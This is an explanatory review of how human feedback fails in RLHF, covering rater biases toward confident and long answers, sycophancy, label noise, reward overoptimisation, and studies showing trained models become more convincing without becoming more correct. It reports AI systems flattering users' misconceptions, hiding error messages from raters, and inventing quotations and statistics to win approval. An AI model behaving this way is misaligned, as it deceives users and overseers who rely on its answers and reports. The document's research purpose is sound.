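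| Requested style | Texts with a factual error, by crowd workers | By the researchers | Errors missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors in the assertive texts than in the cautious ones, while the researchers found more. The last column is a lower bound on the rater false positive rate for factual accuracy, so assertiveness seems to have raised that rate a great deal. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the researchers expected a particular result and their sample had only about 60 texts in each style. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two texts.

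Technical language had no such effect. Crowd workers reported factual errors in 4.4% of texts with long words and technical terms and in 5.1% of texts with simple words, and the researchers also found fewer errors in the technical texts.

Texts rated as more assertive also tended to be rated higher in quality (correlation 0.68). Good answers may sound more assured, so the correlation alone doesn't show that sounding confident raises scores.

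### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a taste for agreement in existing preference labels. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice:

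$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

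Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. Five crowd workers without internet access compared two answers, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The answers were not addressed to the workers, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. Presumably some found the false case more convincing.

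The reward model used for Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices, scored an answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction included no explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time. Both rates are for unusually strong agreeing answers, because the researchers used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

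Later work suggests that raters are only one source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Models with only next-token training rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint after that stage did so to some extent. Sycophancy may therefore begin during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Olmo 3's sycophancy also rose sharply during preference training on pairs that no person had labelled.

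Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers measuring sycophancy have not tested whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. In the regression above, for instance, the researchers used GPT-4 to determine which answer matched the user's views.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of the benefit of RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained a small Llama model with PPO in three settings: open questions with human labels (WebGPT), technical questions with website upvotes as labels (Stack), and conversations with automatically generated preferences (RLCD). To isolate the effect of length, they compared rewards before and after training for answers of similar length. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The average WebGPT answer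 had grown from 100 to 230 tokens.

They then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The table gives win rates against the SFT model.

| Reward | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Target length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| No training, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Whatever the reward model had learned beyond length added almost nothing. But the judges were language models imitating human annotators, and may have had their own bias towards length. The last row also suggests that length alone does not explain the wins. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training towards a longer target must also have changed the content of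 the answers, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

Raters are responsible for only part of the effect. In all three datasets, they chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward models' scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72, a much stronger preference than the raters showed. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found a much weaker correlation of 0.16 in a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. When Wu reversed half of the labels at random, the model still ranked answers partly by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. This bias can't have come from the raters, because the altered labels contained no information about their preferences.

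### Choices that raters do not recognise

Wu also tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, they saw the chosen answer on a new page and had to give a reason for choosing it. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. Psychologists call this choice blindness and first showed it in 2005 by swapping photographs of faces that people had just picked.

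One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer instead, which calls Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". In another case, a participant justified a swapped answer by pointing to its clear list of steps, although the answer they had originally chosen had no such list.

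The 91% figure exaggerates how little people remembered. In about a third of all swaps, participants gave reasons that fit the answer they had actually chosen, so some may have remembered it but skimmed the page or not bothered to object. In 21%, the reasons came from the substituted answer, and in most of the rest they were too vague to trace to either one, such as "Good response. I like it". The page also showed one answer at a time, whereas annotation tools often show both at once.

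A missed swap also doesn't mean the original label was wrong. An ordinary pipeline records the choice immediately, and nobody swaps it afterwards. Wu had no gold labels, so he couldn't test whether the original choices were right. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, but those labels are other people's opinions. The sample was small and the prompts were easy chat questions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a long proof or a legal brief. It does suggest that many preferences rest on impressions too weak to last from one page to the next.

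Language models are not a safe replacement for human raters. Wu told 15 model judges that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this false claim when their earlier reasoning was still in context. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other judges also became significantly easier to mislead. When Wu correctly stated the judge's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median judge reversed its choice 91% of the time.

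### When wrong labels do the most damage

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of its labels. Reversing 16% of labels at random halved the average gap between the scores that a model with 86 million parameters gave to preferred and rejected answers. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took 33%. The smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

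A narrower gap is not necessarily a problem. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time, the fitted Bradley–Terry gap is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. Reversing 16% of labels at random lowers that rate to 70% and the fitted gap to 0.87, but A still ranks first. Accuracy held up because random reversals mostly do not change the order of answers.

Errors did more harm when they were concentrated on close pairs. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, this nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models. Reversing the same share on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. Compared with the model trained on clean labels, the smaller model changed its preferred answer on 40% of test pairs when the close pairs were reversed and on 23% when the clearest pairs were reversed. This is worrying because raters are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs.

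Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. The loss function only partly supports this. It weights each pair's gradient by $1-\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the score of the labelled winner minus that of the loser. The weight is 0.05 for a clear pair with $m = 3$ and 0.5 for an even pair with $m = 0$. But reversing the label on the clear pair makes $m = -3$ and raises the weight to 0.95, so reversed clear pairs should be the most disruptive. The result needs replication and a better explanation.

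The test is also harsher than real uncertainty. A rater who guesses on close pairs gets about half of them wrong, but Wu reversed all of them. Raters could approach that error rate only if something, such as a confident tone, systematically drew them to the worse answer.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels express no preference at all. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, and classed 57% as answers from people with no opinion to report and 32% as opinions formed on the spot.

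Raters were also inconsistent in PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Among ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and filtering out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If these lapses were random, dropping the people who made them would hardly change the average score. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency.

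Part of the link between severity and consistency may come from the scale. Someone who rates almost every prompt between 90 and 100 can rarely contradict himself by 15 points, so severe raters will tend to look consistent whatever they think. The study also has no gold label for harm, so the changed verdicts may be better or worse than the old ones. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

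### When experts disagree

Inconsistency within one person is different from consistent disagreement between people who each know what they want. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers to invented mental health prompts. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm.

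The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 count as poor. The raters disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on attention deficit disorder.

The raters disagreed most about whether an answer was clear about the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this quality and said in an interview that she gave high marks only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI. Another accepted an answer that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Their average scores were 2.1 and 3.8, so a combined mean of about 3 would match neither standard.

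The psychiatrists' disagreement may matter less for training on pairs than these correlations imply. If one psychiatrist always scores a point lower than another, they still rank any two answers in the same order, and the preference label records only the order. But a psychiatrist who gives nearly every answer a 2 on some quality hardly ranks the answers on that quality at all. The three also weighed the qualities differently, which can reverse the order of two answers. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and for boundaries rose and fell together almost perfectly, while another's were nearly unrelated.

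### Why more raters remove some errors and not others

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to hire more of them and take a majority vote, which works for mistakes they make independently but not for mistakes they share.

Suppose that in 80% of pairs nothing misleads the raters, and each rater picks the better answer 70% of the time. In the other 20%, the worse answer sounds more confident, and each rater picks the better one only 40% of the time. These invented rates give the following shares of correct labels.

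| Raters per pair | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 73% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% | 80% |

Overall accuracy peaks at about 82% with about 30 raters, then falls back towards 80% because the labels on misleading pairs keep getting worse. With one rater, four in ten of those labels are right and partly cancel out the wrong ones. With 101 raters, almost all the labels on misleading pairs favor the confident wrong answer, and the reward model learns such consistent errors far more easily than noise.

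Sharma and colleagues suggest aggregating more people's judgements as one way to reduce sycophancy. This should help with misconceptions that most raters recognise, but make sycophancy worse when most raters share the misconception.

High agreement between raters does not rule out shared errors either. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised reliability from 0.27 to 0.53, in line with the standard formula $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ for $k$ raters with individual reliability $\rho$. For 20 psychiatrists the formula gives 0.88, so another 20 from the same pool would produce nearly the same averages. Both groups could still miss the same problems, and the averages would still combine incompatible views of what a good answer is.

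### What expertise and time buy

Hosking and colleagues' experiment compared crowd workers with researchers, which gives a rough idea of how much careful checking helps. Among texts generated with no instruction about style, the researchers found factual errors in nearly five times as many as the crowd workers did. The crowd workers were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for several kinds of error.

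The researchers differed from the crowd workers in time, knowledge, motivation and expectations, so we can't attribute their advantage to any one of these. A longer deadline is not enough by itself. Wen and colleagues' student programmers had ten minutes per program, yet their ratings still tracked the results of two simple tests more closely than whether the program worked.

Extra time and expertise should help most where there is a fact to find. A rater with an hour to read the statute could probably find out which answer about the tenant's rent is right, and better tools might cut that hour to minutes. The psychiatrists already had expertise and a shared rubric, and they had no factual dispute about the text. More time would not have settled whether an AI system must always remind a distressed user that it is not a professional.

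## Why can quality fall while the ratings rise?

A reward model can rank almost every test pair correctly and still make the policy trained against it worse. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As training continues, overrated answers can replace good ones. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

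The reward model's score can rise while the raters whose judgments it was trained to predict would like the answers less. The raters' own approval can also rise while the work gets worse, if they see only part of it.

### How selection magnifies small errors

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change, so any effect comes from selection alone.

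Suppose the true quality $q$ of a model's answers averages zero with a variance of 1, and the reward model's score $\hat r$ is the true quality plus an independent random error $e$ with a variance of 0.5. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an answer with a given score is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid \hat r] = \hat r \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

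as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out. The fraction here is two thirds, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2. The best of 16 answers has an average score of 2.16 and an average quality of 1.44. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 3.97 and 2.65. The reward model exaggerates the gain by half, but quality keeps rising.

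Quality falls only if the reward model's errors are worse among the top-scoring answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains something the reward model overrates so much that the answer outscores every normal one, although its true quality is −1. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so accuracy on held-out pairs would hardly change. With 16 samples, the chance that an overrated answer is sampled and selected is 1.6%, and average quality is 1.40. With 1,000 samples, the chance is 63% and average quality drops to 0.34. Reinforcement learning can cause this drop faster than sampling, because each time the policy writes an overrated answer, the update makes similar answers more likely.

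Length is a realistic example. If longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding extra text after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues mention that optimised policies in their other experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

### The overoptimisation curves

Measuring this effect with human raters would take an enormous number of labels. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling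 or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the improvement diminishes. Both depend on the optimisation method and the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope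 is infinite.

For best-of-n sampling, they computed the KL divergence directly from the number of samples:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, which are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Samples $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
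| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 180,000 | 11.10 | 3.33 | 0.00 |

The gain peaks where the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero, at $d = \alpha/2\beta \approx 1.67$, or about 43 samples. Four samples give nearly three quarters of that maximum. At $d = \alpha/\beta \approx 3.33$, the gain has fallen back to zero. A developer who watched only the proxy's score would see it keep rising past 43 samples and have no reason to stop.

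The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, but its coefficients come from a separate fit, so the table can't be used to determine where PPO should stop. PPO moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement. A KL divergence that is safe for one method can therefore be far too large or needlessly small for the other. PPO also reached a higher peak gold score.

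The problem also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's win rates in place of a gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

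Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less, as larger policies did in Hou and colleagues' experiments, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If the larger policy had gained less because its mistakes were harder for the proxy to detect, its gap should have been wider. It more likely gained less because it had less room to improve, though the comparison covers only two policy sizes.

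The main limitation is that the gold model's scores count as correct by definition. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its training data, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. The proxies and the gold model also share an architecture and may share blind spots. If they do, optimising against a model of real people's preferences could go wrong sooner. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

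### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed, they prove that

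$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from $K$ applies even to a perfect reward model, because a policy that stays close to its starting point can only be so selective. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and, in this model, reveal nothing about any others. The policy can't do better than pick the best relevant answer among those.

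The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%. The formula also implies that developers should increase $K$ roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller $K$ wastes some of the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then recorded the best gold score each proxy reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak score grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels contained no noise. The fit was only slightly looser when random noise changed a third of the labels.

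The slow growth is better established than its exact shape, since plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. They selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a policy, and no people took part.

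### Drift away from the labelled answers

In the standard pipeline, the reward model is trained on answers from the SFT model. Each update to the policy makes its answers a little less like those. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this drift can do harm even with unlimited labels if the reward model is too simple to represent the raters' preferences exactly. Similarly, a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve may match it closely there but slope the wrong way further along, and more data from the first stretch doesn't help.

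The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. In their PPO runs, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the strength of the penalty. The penalty prevented some of the decline only by limiting that distance, as stopping early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

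Developers can also ask raters to label the current policy's answers and train a new reward model on those labels. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each starting with a new reward model, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k$$

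With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, one stage gives a gain of 3.1, two give 5.2 and four give 7.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It assumes that the coefficients stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many stages, because the gain would then grow without limit. Fresh solutions helped in Lanchantin and colleagues' maths experiments, which agrees with the direction of the prediction, but they had an answer key to label each new solution with almost no effort. Human raters are slower, and they may make the same mistakes about the new answers as about the old ones.

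Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct for drift without new labels. They periodically retrained the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the policy is now three times as likely as the SFT model to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the SFT model. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, according to a gold reward model. On a chatbot task, it gained about 3 points for each of two models.

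The weights may not account for much of the improvement. In single runs on the summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%, but changing only the reference point of the KL penalty gave 67.5%. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. A more basic limit is that if the policy starts writing something unlike any of the labelled answers, we cannot learn what raters would think of it by reweighting the old pairs.

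### Reward models that ignore irrelevant features

Another approach tries to stop the reward model from learning accidental patterns in the first place. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, made their reward model compress each answer into a short internal code before scoring it. Training rewards the code for predicting the rater's choice and penalises it for carrying any other information about the answer:

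$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \lambda\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

Here $X$ is the pair of answers, $S$ is the code, $Y$ is the rater's choice, $I$ is mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They noticed that answers which GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model, for example by repetition or needless caution, had codes far from those of the SFT model's answers, so they added a penalty on that distance as an alternative to the KL penalty.

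Miao and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 judge the results. With an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty, win rates fell markedly late in training. Adding a KL penalty stopped the fall but limited the gains. The compressed reward model prevented the fall on prompts that asked for help, but only partly prevented it on prompts that tested harmlessness. On the harmlessness prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B trained with the compressed reward model alone won 30% and lost 38% of its comparisons with the version that used an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. With the new distance penalty added, it won 34% and lost 27%.

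GPT-4 both judged the answers and identified the exploits, so these results show that the method reduces faults GPT-4 can recognise. The compression also removes only what is irrelevant to the raters' choices, not everything irrelevant to quality. If a confident tone reliably misleads raters, it predicts their choices and the code will retain it.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

Even if the reward model predicts raters perfectly, quality can fall while ratings rise. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for raters who judge sensibly but see only part of what happened.

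In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers, and the rater sees only a log file. The agent can then stop, try to install CUDA (a toolkit for programming graphics cards) with normal logging, or try to install it with a command that discards error messages. The log shows a successful installation with either command, but if the second command fails, the log is exactly the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

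Suppose a successful installation is worth 11 points to the user, stopping is worth 1, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. Suppose also that the installation works half the time, and that when a rater sees a log with no message about CUDA, she thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped or hid a failure. She then values that log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5.

| Agent's choice | True average value | Average value to the rater |
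|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The rater dislikes a silent log, but she dislikes a visible failure more. Training on her preferences therefore favours hiding errors, which raises the rating by one point and lowers the true value by half a point. More generally, if a hidden failure is worth $r$ points less than a visible one, training favours hiding whenever the rater thinks the probability that a silent log conceals a failure is below $5/(5+r)$. Here $r = 1$, so she would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure before training favoured showing errors.

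Making raters more suspicious can backfire. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop, since trying and showing the errors is worth −2.5 on average. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values the silent log at −4.4, so training favours trying and showing the errors over stopping. If she is less than 83% sure, training favours hiding the errors, so no level of suspicion leads the agent to stop.

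Raters can also encourage an agent to show off its successes. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation normally produces no message, so the rater can't distinguish it from no attempt. If the rater is too quick to doubt that a silent installation happened, training favours long logs that prove it worked, although the user would rather not have them. If she is too quick to assume it happened, training favours skipping the installation.

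Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only ways for such training to go wrong, given unlimited comparisons and a rater who always sees the same thing when the same thing happens. Let $J$ be a policy's true value, $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ its value to the rater, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average amounts by which she overestimates and underestimates its work. By definition,

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

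If training picks a policy with a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the best policy, its $E^+ - E^-$ must also be higher. Either the rater overestimates the work more (deceptive inflation), or she underestimates it less because the policy has sacrificed real value to impress her (overjustification), or both. Neither requires an intention to deceive, and the argument applies to DPO as well as to RLHF with a reward model.

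The remedies for overoptimisation don't remove this incentive. A KL penalty only limits how far the policy can shift in response, and fresh labels from a rater with the same restricted view recreate it. Lang and colleagues suggest giving the training algorithm information about what the rater can see and what she believes about the rest. They tested this with a simulated rater in four small cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong action. The adjusted version chose the right action in three, though they attribute one of those to luck.

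The method failed in the CUDA case worked through in the table. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of ratings is enough to estimate separate values for the two. For real agents, the method would also require modeling what each rater believes about thousands of steps she never saw. Lang and colleagues mention the more practical option of paying for full inspection of some of the work and combining those ratings with cheaper ones based on a partial view.

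## Does training on approval make models more convincing but no more correct?

Lang and colleagues used worked examples and a simulated rater to support their argument about raters who see only part of the work. Wen and colleagues tested the idea on people in a study presented at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. They trained models against three different rewards, had people judge answers from before and after training, and compared those judgments with gold labels. Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. Other researchers have since found serious faults in the training code, so it matters which parts of the result depend on that code.

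### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five readers with no time limit had determined the correct option. The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark of hard algorithmic tasks, and a solution counted as correct if it passed the full test suite.

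Llama 2 7B answered the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote the programs. Both were trained with SFT and then PPO. For reading, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific one was trained to imitate people who had judged arguments about QuALITY questions in an earlier study. The general one was trained on about 39,000 Chatbot Arena votes on all kinds of prompts. For programming, they used the hand-written reward for passing the two easiest tests, so no human choices entered that run directly. The programming run can show what happens when the reward relies on a shortcut that people also take, but not what a model learns from people's preferences.

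People judged the finished models in every case. The researchers hired 45 readers and 20 student programmers, gave each ten practice items, and dropped those who were careless, cheated, or simply agreed with the model, which left 35 readers and 10 programmers. Readers had three minutes per question, with the whole passage on screen, and earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers had ten minutes. No evaluator knew which model had written an answer or saw the same question twice. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator put the chance that it was correct above 50%.

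These evaluators were probably more careful than most people who label training data. But 5,000 tokens take about 15 minutes to read at ordinary speed, so in three minutes they could only search the passage for the relevant part.

### Approval and error rose together

For each dataset, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions. The table shows approval as a change in points, and the other rates before and after PPO.

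| Task and training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Rater false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The readers were poor at this task even before PPO, when more than 40% of their verdicts were wrong. After PPO against the task-specific reward model, 58.5% were wrong, which on this sample is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

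The table also contains enough information to work out where the extra approval came from. In the notation used earlier, the error rate is $c(1-t) + (1-c)f$, the correct answers that evaluators reject plus the wrong ones that they accept. Subtracting it from approval gives

$$\text{approval} - \text{error rate} = c\,(2t - 1)$$

If accuracy stays the same, the difference between the approval rate and the evaluators' error rate can change only if evaluators accept more or fewer of the correct answers. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so acceptance of correct programs hardly changed and practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, approval rose by 6.0 points and the error rate by 15.6. If about half of the answers were correct, the share of correct answers that evaluators accepted fell by about 10 points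 after training, and they also accepted many more of the wrong ones.

The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained models' work. Readers used their full three minutes on both models' answers, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for most evaluators (71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming), so the result was not due to a few gullible people. With only ten programmers, though, the rise in programming was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

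### How firm is the finding of no improvement?

For two separate samples of 250 answers with accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval for a difference in accuracy is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{250} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{250}} \approx \pm 9 \text{ points}$$

Comparing two models on the same questions often gives a tighter interval, but here it may not have helped much. Only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is more accurate. Wen and colleagues chose 200 questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and only 50 on which they differed, then reweighted the results to represent the whole dataset. If the models differed on 30% of all questions, the interval from those 50 would be about ±8 points. The study found no improvement, but it could easily have missed a real gain of several points.

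Even so, a gain of that size would explain little of the rise in approval. Each extra point of accuracy adds $J$ points of approval, where $J = t - f$ is the evaluability measure from earlier. When half the answers are correct, $J$ is 1 minus twice the error rate, or 0.14 to 0.18 for the readers before PPO. A real gain of nine points would therefore have added less than two points of approval. For the programmers, $J$ was roughly 0.36 if about a third of the programs were correct, so the same gain would have added about three points, far short of the 14.3 observed.

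The evidence for a rise in the false positive rate is stronger than the evidence on accuracy. The rate was measured on questions that both models got wrong, about 100 per comparison if the researchers balanced their sample evenly. With that many questions, the rises of 18 to 24 points have an interval of about ±13 points. By contrast, the six-point rise in approval with the task-specific reward model could be due to chance.

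### Why wrong answers passed

On the reading questions, both the SFT model and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model's was more persuasive. Both models chose the wrong option on a question about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The SFT model offered a loose general argument, while the trained model produced what looked like quotations with economic statistics, and an evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. The SFT model also contradicted itself more often, sometimes defending one option at the start of an argument and the other by the end.

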